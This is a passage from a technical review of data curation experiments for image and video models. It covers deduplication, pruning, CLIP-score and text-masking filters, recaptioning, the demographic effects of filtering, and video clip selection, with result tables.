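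In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent test, using MS1MV3, a collection of 5.2 million face photographs of about 93,000 people that earlier researchers had already cleaned. To deduplicate it, they matched photographs of the same person by perceptual hash and kept the largest file from each group. As a control, they randomly removed the same number of photographs of each person as deduplication had. They trained every network for 250,000 updates, with two runs for each version of the data.

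| Training set | Photographs removed | Average accuracy on five face tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 97.20 |
| Duplicates removed, strict threshold | 11.66% | 97.22 |
| Duplicates removed, middle threshold | 15.44% | 97.27 |
| Random control for the middle threshold | 15.44% | 97.18 |
| Duplicates removed, loose threshold | 19.77% | 97.22 |

The gain of 0.07 points is tiny, and Dias and colleagues picked the best of three thresholds on the same tests they report. The gain in speed is larger. With the middle threshold, the network matched the full set's best score after 24% fewer updates, while the random control never matched it. But neither of the other two thresholds consistently reduced the number of updates needed. On two further test collections, the middle-threshold network, stopped early, scored slightly below the fully trained baseline at six of eight settings. Removing 15%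 of the photographs as duplicates thus had little effect on the scores, and worked slightly better than removing 15% at random.

### Dropping the examples a network finds easy

Pruning by difficulty removes more than duplicates, and the theory from Sorscher and colleagues predicts large gains from it when data is plentiful. In the earlier experiments they review, the results vary by dataset. One method briefly trains about ten networks and scores each image by the networks' average error on it. Training on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10 by this score, or the hardest three quarters of CIFAR-100, did not reduce accuracy.

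ImageNet was harder to prune. Birodkar and colleagues kept 90% of it, and a later method kept 80% by training a large ensemble of networks and selecting the images on which the networks were least certain. If the ensemble has ten networks, scoring the images takes about as much compute as ten full training runs. Each later run on the pruned set saves a fifth of a full run, so the method saves compute overall only after about fifty uses.

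Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores on ImageNet and found that most did poorly, except those that needed the most compute. They therefore designed a score that needs less compute and no labels. They clustered the embeddings from a self-supervised network and treated an image as hard if it was far from the nearest cluster centre. This score performed about as well as the best scores that use labels. SemDeDup prefers images far from the centroid based on the same idea, though choosing images at random worked equally well there.

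These successes involved mild pruning. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (2023) tested much stronger pruning and found that drawing a new random subset for each epoch worked better than choosing a small subset once. With 5% of CIFAR-10 per epoch, random sampling reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for the best pruning method. It also beat the pruning methods on ImageNet when each epoch used 10% of the data or less. The pruning methods improved when they chose a new subset in each round, but random sampling still did better.

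The reason is probably that changing the subset lets the network train on more of the images. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, and a network that trains on a fixed subset uses the same 2,500 in every epoch. If each new subset avoids the images already used, 20 epochs cover all 50,000 with the same amount of compute. The result agrees with Ayed and Hayou's finding that scoring methods fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less, but it adds a stronger baseline than the fixed random subset in their comparison.

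Drawing a new random subset every epoch saves compute, but it requires storing the whole collection, and it doesn't help someone who can afford to label only 2,500 images. For a developer who mainly wants a shorter training run, though, it is the baseline that other methods should beat. Another control for SemDeDup would be to train on the full LAION subset for half as many updates, which amounts to drawing a new random half every epoch. If that model did as well as the one trained on the deduplicated half, the saving in compute would not come from removing duplicates.

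### Duplicates and copying by image generators

An image generator can learn to output a picture that appears many times in its training data, a risk that downstream scores do not measure. NVIDIA lists this risk in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* as one of its reasons for deduplicating video.

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI tried to stop its image generator from reproducing training images. The images that an early model reproduced were mostly simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the data set, including some images that differed in useful ways, such as pictures of the same clock at different times of day. Engineers worried that this would make the model worse, so they trained one model with the duplicates and one without. Human judges slightly preferred the images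 from the model trained without them. OpenAI also gave that model 50,000 captions from its training data, searched the training set for matches to the resulting images, and found no copies.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on LAION. They generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption as a likely case of memorisation if many of its pictures were nearly identical. A strict measure of pixel distance confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

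The search found copies of 109 of the 350,000 images, or 0.03%, even though these were the images most likely to be copied. It did not cover rarely repeated images, so it can't show how much less often the model copies those. A second experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of duplicates. Carlini and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, produced about a million pictures and recovered 1,280 training images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, or 11% of the training set, the number recovered fell by 23%, to 986.

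*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* found that captions matter about as much as duplication. Copying was common in generators trained with captions, while those trained without them often did not copy at all. A caption that belongs to only one picture can lead the generator to reproduce that picture. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found another kind of copying that deduplication does not prevent, in which the generator reproduces most of a picture but varies one part of it. This can happen with product photographs made from a shared template. A search for near-duplicates may miss them because the pattern of the product differs in each one. Some models produced such copies even though their developers had already deduplicated the data.

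### Fewer pictures of some groups of people

The similarity threshold also affects which people remain in the dataset. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on 375 million LAION pairs with models trained on the half that SemDeDup kept. The two did about equally well on standard tests. The paper also measured how accurately each model recognised 52 kinds of people, such as nurses or dancers, in FACET, a set of photographs that annotators labelled with apparent gender, skin tone and age. The gap between two groups is the difference in how often the model correctly labels, for example, the nurses in each group as nurses.

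Slyman and colleagues also proposed a change to the algorithm. Users describe the groups they care about in words, and CLIP's text network turns each description into an embedding. Within each cluster, the program tracks how well the images kept so far match each description. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least well-matched description. Their experiment used 110 descriptions combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.

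| Gap in recognition (percentage points) | Full data | SemDeDup, half kept | FairDeDup, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average of the 52 kinds | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older people, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

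SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and the average gap for skin tone, but narrowed the others slightly. FairDeDup reduced most gaps relative to SemDeDup, but not the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

These figures are not enough to tell whether the choice of images caused the changes. Slyman and colleagues trained every model for 16 epochs, so the two models with half the data also got half the updates, and less training might widen the gaps whichever images a model sees. They did not train a model on a random half of the data for comparison.

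In a smaller test, Slyman and colleagues ran SemDeDup and FairDeDup on the FACET photographs, with ten different clusterings, and counted who remained. The share of people whom annotators had not labelled as masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and 32.3% with FairDeDup. The share outside the lighter skin tones fell from 51.3% to 50.5% with SemDeDup and 51.1% with FairDeDup. These losses were about a percentage point or less but consistent across the clusterings. They may occur because the embedding network distinguishes less finely among people from less common groups, so more of their photographs pass as duplicates of one another. FairDeDup relies on the same kind of network to assess who is in a picture, so it can correct only the imbalances that the network detects.

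## Experiments that filter image and caption pairs for quality

Even without duplicates, a web collection contains many pairs whose captions barely describe the image. Most captions are alt text, which is meant for readers who cannot see the image, but site owners often leave it vague or write it to attract search engines. An image-text model learns little from such pairs, so developers score each pair and drop those below a threshold. Whether this helps depends on the filter, the amount of training and the test used to evaluate the model.

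### One pool, one training program

The standard test of filtering methods is DataComp, a benchmark that Gadre and colleagues built. Entrants may change only which pairs they select. To build the pool that entrants select from, the team extracted about 88 billion image URLs with captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed the 19% that classifiers marked as unsafe, then the near-duplicates of test images, and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest.

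The benchmark has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale, the model trains on as many samples as the pool has pairs. Larger scales also use larger models. One run takes about 4 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and about 40,000 at the largest.

The most widely used filter is the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between a trained CLIP model's embeddings of the image and the caption. Gadre and colleagues compared it with several others:

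- **CLIP score**: keep the 30% of pairs with the highest scores from OpenAI's larger CLIP model.
- **LAION-style**: keep pairs with English captions and a score above 0.28 from OpenAI's smaller CLIP model, as LAION did.
- **Basic**: keep English captions of more than two words whose images are neither tiny nor very elongated.
- **Text-based**: keep English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet category.
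- **Image-based**: sort the image embeddings into 100,000 clusters and keep the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training images.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet (%), 12.8M pool | ImageNet (%), 128M pool | ImageNet (%), 1.28B pool | ImageNet (%), 12.8B pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 72.3 |
| Basic | 23% | 3.8 | 22.6 | 51.6 | – |
| Text-based | 25% | 4.6 | 25.5 | 56.1 | – |
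| Image-based | 23% | 4.3 | 26.8 | 57.2 | – |
| LAION-style | 10% | 3.1 | 23.0 | 55.3 | 75.5 |
| CLIP score | 30% | 5.1 | 27.3 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| Image-based and CLIP score | 11% | 3.9 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 79.2 |

Every filter beat the unfiltered pool at every scale. The best filter led by 2.6 points at the smallest scale, 12.1 and 17.2 at the middle two, and 6.9 at the largest. Random subsets never did better than the full pool, so the gains come from which pairs the filters keep.

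The combined filter kept 1.4 billion pairs from the largest pool, and these pairs make up a data set called DataComp-1B. The model trained on it scored 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, which was trained with the same compute. It also beat a larger model trained on LAION-2B with nine times as much compute.

Part of the combined filter's lead comes from selecting images that resemble the test images. At the largest scale, adding the image-based filter to the CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the average over all 38 tasks by only 1.3. On the tasks that match images with captions, the LAION-style filter did better than both the combined filter and the CLIP score alone. Across all the models that Gadre and colleagues trained, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the 38-task average, but it correlated negatively with accuracy on some individual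 tasks.

### Text inside the images

A CLIP model can match a book cover to its caption by reading the title, without learning what anything looks like. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the image matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched it, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine".

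Their filter finds the regions of an image that contain text, paints them over with the average colour of the surrounding pixels and computes the CLIP score between the painted image and the original caption. It drops pairs with low scores, and training uses the unpainted originals of the rest. Of the 500 pairs, the filter removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It also removed 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched, and 76 of the 234 in which the picture matched and contained no text, so it discards many usable pairs.

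The filter still worked much better than the plain CLIP score. On DataComp's 128-million pool, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 33.0%. The gap was as large on 64 million pairs from LAION, which had already been filtered by CLIP score. Scoring those pairs with CLIP again and keeping the better half lowered accuracy slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%, whereas masking the text in the images before scoring raised it to 32.5%.

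To test how text in images affects training, Maini and colleagues added artificial pairs to a base of 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and tested the models on ten categories. Pictures that matched their captions improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not they contained text. Pictures in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as pictures with wrong captions, and each one lowered accuracy three to four times as much as a good pair raised it.

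In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a less compute-intensive way to keep a CLIP model from recognising text in images. OpenAI had trained CLIP without mirrored images, so the model recognises mirrored text poorly but a mirrored dog as easily as an unmirrored one. Yu and colleagues computed the CLIP score on the mirrored image and dropped pairs that scored below 0.19.

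Adding pictures that help a model on tests that require reading can lower its accuracy on other tests. Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained on filtered data did badly at recognising digits, so they used a vision-language model to find 1.6 million pictures with digits in the pool and put them back. Average accuracy on two digit tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. The number of samples was fixed, so the added pictures displaced others.

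Their largest single gain in the later stages also came from using information about the test tasks. They weighted each cluster of images by its similarity to the training sets of 22 of the 38 tasks, which raised the average score from 32.2% to 35.2%. Recipes tuned on the 128-million pool did not carry over consistently to the 1.28-billion pool.

Yu and colleagues trained at least ten models for each setting. Across runs on identical data, the 38-task average had a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the best of ten runs scored up to 0.9 points above the mean. A half-point difference between two filters, each tested with a single run, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

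### Networks trained to filter

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more accurate CLIP models filter data better, in which case developers could use each new model to filter data for the next. The researchers filtered the 128-million pool with many CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. The filtering model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the new model's accuracy. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's CLIP models, although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. Yu and colleagues likewise got no improvement from filtering with a much stronger CLIP model.

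How well a network filtered depended on the data it had trained on. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a cleaned collection, and replaced more and more of them with raw web pairs. As the raw share grew, the networks' own accuracy declined gradually, but their value as filters collapsed with even a small share of raw pairs, and the data they selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A likely reason is that a network trained on mismatched pairs learns to give them higher scores, and a filter selects pairs by score alone.

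Their best filter is a small CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions and then fine-tuned on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning collections. The table compares it with the other methods on the 128-million pool. The figures for Yu and colleagues are averages over ten runs.

| Filter, 128-million pool | Pairs kept (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Average of 38 tasks (%) |
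|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| CLIP score | 38 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Image-based and CLIP score | 14 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, text masked | 25 | 33.0 | 36.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, all stages | 23 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, trained filter | about 19 | 37.1 | 37.3 |

The trained filter's lead is much larger on ImageNet than on the 38-task average, and much of that difference comes from fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet's pictures. On the 1.28-billion pool, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and the 38-task average from 55.0% to 56.0%. It also improved results on a close copy of ImageNet, on drawings and on objects in unusual positions. Adding the same pictures directly to the training set improved results on ImageNet and the close copy, but not on drawings or on objects in unusual positions.

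On the full pool, the filter kept the top 15% of pairs, and a model trained on them reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on DataComp-1B with the same compute. The 357 million checked pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A model trained directly on the checked pairs and on pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP reached 77.4%, and adding the checked pairs to the filter's selection did not change the result. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final model.

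### Choosing whole batches

All these filters score each pair alone, but a CLIP-style model learns by comparing the pairs in a batch. A photograph of a golden retriever is easy to match to its caption if the other captions in the batch describe bridges and cakes, and harder if they describe Labradors. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) therefore selected whole batches rather than individual pairs in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*.

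Their score uses two models, the one in training (with parameters $\theta$) and a reference model trained beforehand on carefully selected data (with parameters $\theta^*$). For a batch $B$ with loss $\ell$, it is

$$s(B) = \ell(B\mid\theta) - \ell(B\mid\theta^*).$$

The score is near zero when the model in training has already learned the batch, because both losses are low, and when the captions are wrong, because both losses are high. It is high only for data that the reference model handles well and the model in training does not yet.

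There are too many possible batches to score them all, so the program builds one step by step. For example, it draws 163,840 pairs at random and picks 2,048 of them by their individual scores. It then rescores the remaining pairs given those already chosen, picks 2,048 more, and repeats this until the batch has 32,768 pairs.

Evans and colleagues compared this method with training on random batches over 3 billion samples. When the method discarded half of the drawn pairs, the model matched the random baseline's final performance after 2 billion samples. It needed 1 billion when the method discarded 80%, and 0.67 billion at 90%. Choosing pairs individually by the same score gave smaller gains, which did not keep growing as more pairs were discarded.

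When 80% of the pairs are discarded, scoring makes each update take 2.3 times as much compute as an ordinary one, even if the program stores the reference model's results. Training with a third as many updates therefore saves only about a fifth of the compute. Scoring the images at lower resolution, and training on half of them at that resolution, cut the overhead to about 10%. The best model of this kind used roughly a tenth of the compute to match one trained on 40 billion random samples.

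The method still depends on earlier filtering, because the strongest reference models were trained on about 700 million strictly selected pairs, and pairs that resemble those get higher scores.

### Writing new captions

Filtering by CLIP score can discard a good image because of its caption. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) kept such images and used BLIP2, a captioning model, to write new captions for them. One of the original web captions was "Italien - Ligurien", which names a region but doesn't describe what the image shows.

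On the 128-million pool, the best mixture kept the original captions for the top-scoring pairs, used generated captions for the other images and dropped generated pairs that still scored too low. It beat the best DataComp filter by about 2 points on ImageNet and 4 on the 38-task average. The largest gain was in matching images with captions. The average score on this task was 19.7% with the top 30% of original pairs, 38.0% with the mixture and 41.7% with generated captions for the whole pool. BLIP2 had trained on one of the two collections used to compute that average, but the advantage also held on the other.

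Generated captions describe the picture more faithfully but resemble one another. Nguyen and colleagues saw the harm from this similarity when they fine-tuned the captioning model on COCO's human-written captions. The model's score on a standard captioning test rose from 80.6 to 119.7, but the number of distinct three-word sequences in a million of its captions fell from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. A CLIP model trained on the new captions reached 22.7% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 28.1%.

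The gain on ImageNet also shrank as the pool grew, from 2.5 points at 400 million pairs to 1.2 at 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that generated text adds fewer new words than web text as a collection grows. The improvement in matching images with captions persisted at every scale.

### Strict filters for short training, looser ones for long

In DataComp, the training budget depends on the size of the pool. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* instead keeps the pool at 128 million pairs and varies the budget from 32 million to 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, a LAION-style filter that keeps 10% of the pool beat no filtering by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tasks. The lead shrank as the budget grew, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool did better. By that point, the model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

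To see how this can happen, suppose a pool has 10 million good pairs and 20 million weaker ones. A model learns 10 units from its first look at a good pair and 6 from its first look at a weaker one, and each repeat of a pair adds 20% less than the previous look. A strict filter keeps only the good pairs, and a loose one keeps all 30 million.

| Samples seen (millions) | Passes, strict | Learned, strict (million units) | Passes, loose | Learned, loose (million units) |
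|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 244 | 1 | 220 |
| 60 | 6 | 369 | 2 | 396 |
| 90 | 9 | 433 | 3 | 537 |
| 300 | 30 | 499 | 10 | 982 |

On the fourth pass, the model gains only 5.1 units from a good pair, less than it would gain from a weaker pair it has never seen. After that, training only on the strict set wastes compute, and the total gain from that set can never exceed 500 million units, however long training lasts.

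Training on every pair equally often isn't ideal either. With 60 million samples, four passes over the good pairs and one over the weaker ones yield 415 million units, more than either column of the table. Yu and colleagues similarly repeated their best-scoring pairs twice as often as their worst. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.5 points and the 38-task average by 0.1, which is within the variation between runs.

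The paper's own model describes the error rather than units learned. After $n$ samples of fresh data, the error is

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d,$$

where $d$ is the part that no amount of data removes and $b$ is a negative number that measures the quality of the data. After $k$ passes over the same data, $b$ shrinks to $b\cdot 2^{-k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of passes that halves it. The fitted $b$ was −0.18 for the best-scoring tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best. Doubling the amount of fresh data therefore removes about 12% of the reducible error with the best tenth and 7% with the fourth. After four passes, the best tenth taught less per sample than the fourth-best did when new.

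To predict the result of mixing several tenths, the model averages their values of $b$ and multiplies $\tau$ by the number of tenths, because a larger set loses usefulness more slowly. For ImageNet, it predicts that the top 10% is best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Training runs matched the first and last of these predictions, with the top 10% best at 32 million samples and the top 30% best at 640 million.

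These thresholds probably do not apply to larger pools. A CLIP-style model compares every image with many captions, so ten times as many pairs give a hundred times as many possible comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* notes that the reversal could come much later than 35 passes. DataComp's results fit this. Its combined filter gives each pair about nine passes at every scale, but it did worse than the looser CLIP-score filter at the smallest scale, where it keeps 1.4 million pairs, and better at scales of 128 million pairs and above.

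Gadre and colleagues also list two models of the same size that each saw about 13 billion samples. One made about 32 passes over LAION-400M and reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while the other made about 6 passes over LAION-2B and reached 73.1%. Repeating 400 million pairs 32 times therefore barely lowered accuracy, though the two sets differ slightly in how strictly LAION filtered them. The fitted model also doesn't account for batch size, which affects accuracy in this kind of training, because all its runs used batches of 4,096 pairs.

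### Whose images the filters remove

A low CLIP score can mean that a caption is wrong or that CLIP represents it poorly. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so an accurate caption in Thai may score as badly as a wrong one in English.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured which pairs in DataComp's smallest pool passed the CLIP-score filter, which keeps 30% overall. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. This implies that about 20% of the other captions passed, and that English would make up about 57% of the filtered set. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates. Websites with country codes from outside the West were over-represented among those with the lowest pass rates. The gap between Western and other countries was smaller among English captions alone, but sometimes remained.

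Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. For images, the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and kept the 11,000 pictures with exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. A second labelling method, based on CLIP's own embeddings, gave a smaller difference, with pass rates of 25% and 28%.

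Hong and colleagues call the pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes already rare groups at higher rates than common ones. Their results for race do not fit it well. Images grouped as White were the most common, at 66.8%, but passed less often than those grouped as Latino or Black. Only images grouped as Asian had a lower pass rate.

The team cautions that the gender, age and race labels are guesses from software that makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Some of the difference may also come from the captions, because some groups may appear more often on sites with good alt text.

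The pass rates show that a filter can treat groups unequally without using any information about them. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* had described CLIP-score and text-masking filters, which use no such information, as neutral by design, and Maini and colleagues had written that theirs contains no group bias. Masking the text in an image does not remove the problem, because the final decision still depends on a CLIP score.

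Hong and colleagues trained no models, so their work cannot show how much the missing data matters. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on a large Google collection. The first used only pairs with English captions, the second used pairs in all languages, and the third used the same multilingual pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each version on 10 billion samples, with three runs per version.

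| Test | English only (%) | All languages (%) | All languages, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six world regions | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

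The English-only filter gave better results on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and worse results on every test with wider coverage. The model trained on English pairs identified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. It correctly identified household objects 29.9% of the time in homes with the lowest incomes and 62.4% of the time in those with the highest. Training on translated global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4.

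Apart from landmarks, the gains are only 1.0 to 1.7 points with translation. Without translation, the gains are mostly within the variation between runs, so much of the benefit depends on translating the foreign captions into a language the model can use well. The losses on ImageNet and COCO are larger, at 2 to 5 points. A developer who judges filters by ImageNet accuracy, as most of the experiments above do, would choose the English-only set without seeing the gains elsewhere.

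Pouget and colleagues found that training in the right order can avoid most of this trade-off. Models that trained first on global data and then briefly on English pairs matched or beat the English-only model on ImageNet and COCO, and still outperformed it on the geographically varied tests. Models that started on English pairs stayed behind on those tests even after further training on global data.

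## Experiments that choose which video clips and frames to train on

Anyone who trains on video must choose clips and decide how many frames to take from each. Few public experiments test either choice, partly because a team must first build software that cuts, scores and stores the clips. *VidaForge* notes that reports on leading video models rarely state their thresholds or test single processing steps in controlled training runs. The paper uses its own toolkit to compare a broad pool of clips with a smaller, cleaner one.

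### What the filters removed

The team took 200,000 videos from a public collection and cut them at scene changes into 716,000 clips. Programs then scored each clip from 0 to 1 on exposure and contrast, movement, attractiveness and freedom from visible text. Clips that passed all four thresholds went on to deduplication, which favoured the highest-scoring clips in each group of duplicates. In the end 352,000 clips passed and 364,000 failed. The table counts each failed clip under the first test it failed.

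| Test | Score needed to pass | Share of failed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and contrast | 0.9 | 45.9% |
| Movement | 0.1 | 20.7% |
| Attractiveness | 0.1 | 12.4% |
| Visible text | 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Near-duplicates | – | 1.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | – | 19.2% |

The movement test combines two measurements. Let $v$ be the average change between frames, as FFmpeg measures it, and $r$ the share of frames at which a new shot begins. The score is

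$$\left(1-2^{-v/8}\right)\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{0.05}\right).$$

A clip without cuts passes if $v$ is at least 1.2. The second factor falls to zero when $r$ reaches 5%, which is one cut every 2.5 seconds because the program checks for cuts at 8 frames a second. Fast montages therefore fail, as do still scenes.

Exposure and contrast account for nearly half of the failures, and duplicates account for about 76,000 clips, or 11% of the pool. Some failed clips could still be useful. One that failed on exposure, movement and attractiveness shows an engine repair, and a model that has to recognise what hands do with objects could probably learn from it.

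### One pass over everything or two over half

The team set aside clips for validation and removed all other clips from the same source videos. That left about 580,000 training clips, half of which had passed the tests. They trained models on four versions of this pool. "Mixed" used all the clips once. The other three used half the clips twice: "Selected" used those that had passed, "Rejected" those that had failed, and "Random" a random half. Every model was therefore trained on about 580,000 clips, counting repeats.

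The team trained two kinds of model from scratch on each version. Wan 2.1 generates video from text, and V-JEPA 2 is a self-supervised model that predicts embeddings of the hidden parts of a clip. They scored Wan 2.1 with VBench, which combines 16 automatic measures of picture quality and agreement with the prompt. They scored V-JEPA 2 by training a small classifier on the frozen network to recognise actions in Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400. The first two score columns give the average and standard deviation of three runs, and the last gives the result of a single run.

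| Training clips | VBench total | Something-Something V2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60.64 ± 0.83 | 16.26 ± 0.15 | 27.2 |
| Selected | 59.74 ± 0.55 | 15.71 ± 0.38 | 26.9 |
| Random | 59.48 ± 0.67 | 15.31 ± 0.19 | 25.5 |
| Rejected | 59.42 ± 1.06 | 15.10 ± 0.34 | 25.8 |

The random half serves as the control, as in the image experiments. Halving the pool at random lowered the score by 0.95 points on Something-Something V2 and by 1.15 points on VBench. Choosing the better half recovered 0.40 and 0.26 points respectively, less than half of what the models lost by seeing fewer different clips.

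Models trained only on clips that had failed a test did almost as well as models trained on the random half, scoring 0.06 points lower on VBench and 0.21 points lower on Something-Something V2.

The clips the filters selected had better exposure and were more attractive on average, but the generator trained on them scored lower than the one trained on the mixed pool on VBench's measure of image quality (47.2 against 50.5) and slightly lower on its measure of attractiveness.

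### How much weight the gaps can bear

The team matched the random seeds, and the mixed pool beat the selected one in all three pairs, by 0.53 to 1.15 points on VBench and by 0.28 to 0.72 points on Something-Something V2. If the two pools were equally good, the mixed pool would win all three pairs on a given test one time in eight. The paired results are stronger evidence than a comparison that ignores the pairing. The VBench gap between the pools, 0.90 points, is about as large as the variation between runs, and on Something-Something V2 the weakest mixed run (16.11%) scored below the best selected run (16.13%).

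The short training is a bigger limitation. Wan trained for 5,950 updates and did not yet produce coherent video consistently. On the VBench measure that checks whether several requested objects appear, all four versions scored below 0.3 out of 100. An accuracy of 16% on Something-Something V2 is far above the 0.6% expected from guessing among its 174 actions, but it is still the accuracy of a network early in training. *VidaForge* warns that the ranking may change with longer training or other kinds of model.

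The experiment also changed filtering and deduplication together. By the embedding measure, 17.6% of the mixed pool was redundant, compared with 0.5% of the selected pool. Excluding redundant clips, the mixed pool still had about 478,000 clips and the selected pool about 288,000, so the mixed pool had far more variety. Training on the mixed pool with only the duplicates removed might have worked better than either, but the team didn't try it.

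Their source collection may also have been unusually clean. In a larger set of clips that the team released from the same collection, 94% are ordinary camera footage and 30% show food scenes. The text filter removed almost nothing from the experimental pool. The filters would probably remove more from raw web video, which has more screen recordings and slide shows.

Validation loss would have led a developer to different choices. For Wan, the models trained on selected clips had the lowest final loss on all three validation sets, including the set of rejected clips. For V-JEPA 2, the models trained on rejected clips had the lowest loss. V-JEPA 2's loss is a poor guide because the network predicts embeddings produced by a slowly changing copy of itself, so a low loss may only mean that those embeddings are easy to predict. In these runs, the loss rose late in training while accuracy on Something-Something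 V2 kept improving.

### Mixing simple and complex clips

Real clips differ in content, length and caption quality at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial videos in which one to three letters move across a black background and bounce off its edges. They chose every letter's font, colour, size and speed, so they could write exact captions and measure errors exactly.

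The text-to-video models had 800 million parameters and were trained on 150,000 two-second clips, in different mixtures of simple and complex scenes. The score below is the peak signal-to-noise ratio for the letters' pixels, in decibels. A rise of 3 dB means the squared error has halved. No model could score much above 23 dB, because the programs that compress the videos before training lose some detail.

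| Training clips | Tested on 1 letter | Tested on 2 letters | Tested on 3 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 letter | 12.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Only 2 letters | 8.6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Only 3 letters | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Equal mixture | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Two thirds 1 letter | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Two thirds 3 letters | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

Training on the equal mixture gave better results than training on any specialised set, even on that set's own kind of scene. The mixture had only a third as many three-letter clips as the three-letter set, but the model trained on it had about half the squared error on three-letter tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models learn colour, size and movement clearly from simple scenes and learn how objects relate from complex ones. If so, a filter that drops simple clips as uninformative could make a model worse at complex scenes.

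The set with two thirds one-letter clips doesn't fit this explanation well. It had more variety than the pure one-letter set and more one-letter clips than the equal mixture, but it did worse than both on one-letter tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that balance matters. A single bad training run would produce the same pattern, so the table is stronger evidence for mixing than for any exact proportion.

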